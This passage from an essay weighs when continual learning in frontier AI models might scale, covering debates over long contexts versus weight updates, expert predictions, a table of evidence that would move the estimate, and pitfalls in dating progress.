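Amodei makes a stronger case than Lambert that the lack of continual learning may not matter. He thinks broad training and long contexts may be enough to produce what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". His main example is programming, where a model can read in minutes a codebase that a new employee might need six months to understand. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code serves as a written memory. In many jobs, nobody has written down what an experienced worker knows.

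They also disagreed about how far contexts can grow. By the estimate above, six months of work would need about 13 million tokens. Patel pointed out that context lengths rose from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens between GPT-3 and GPT-4 Turbo but then grew much more slowly, and that users notice worse results when contexts are very long. Amodei attributed the worse results to training on shorter contexts than the model later has to handle, and called the rest an engineering problem of storing enough data in the chips' memory. If he is right, a company could use long contexts to offer something close to on-the-job learning before anyone scales weight updates.

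More confident predictions have done less well so far. Transformer quotes Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicting that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In September 2026, in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Beren Millidge still said that if AI progress turns out to be slow, the most likely explanation would include failure to solve continual learning. By contrast, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of RL, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. But Sutton has cofounded a company to build agents that learn continually, and a cure for forgetting would still leave the problem of obtaining useful feedback.

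### Step 5: update the estimate

Some observations would justify changing the dates by a year or more.

| Observation | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| A company publishes gains from weight updates over at least two orders of magnitude of compute, and shows that old skills survive | Shorter, because the interval has begun |
| With the same recipe, larger models forget less than smaller ones | Shorter |
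| A competitor reproduces a major result within months, as DeepSeek did with o1 | Shorter |
| Gains keep accumulating over hundreds of updates | Shorter |
| Larger models forget more, or gains stop after a few weeks | Longer |
| Developers regularly discard the updated weights and start again from an older version | Longer, because the learning isn't accumulating |
| Customers or regulators require a full review of every update | Longer, especially in medicine and finance |
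| Notes and long contexts become good enough for most jobs | Longer for weight updates, though users may get the benefits sooner |

Several mistakes could distort the estimate even if all the facts are right.

- Dating the method from an announcement. Cursor was already updating Tab when it described the same approach for Composer, about five months later. At the other extreme, counting from the 1989 work on forgetting would make the method 37 years old.
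- Treating a product launch as proof of scale. Composer's updates reach paying customers, but by the estimate above a year of them uses less than a thousandth of the projected frontier's compute.
- Confusing how often a model changes with how much it learns. A new version every five hours may be only slightly better than the last.
- Counting the compute that went into the base model. A small update to a very large model is still a small update.
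- Treating better notes as evidence that weight updates scale. An agent can improve a great deal while its weights stay the same.
- Assuming that companies have published their best results. Outsiders learned of OpenAI's RL curves only when it released o1, and they may learn about continual learning in the same way.
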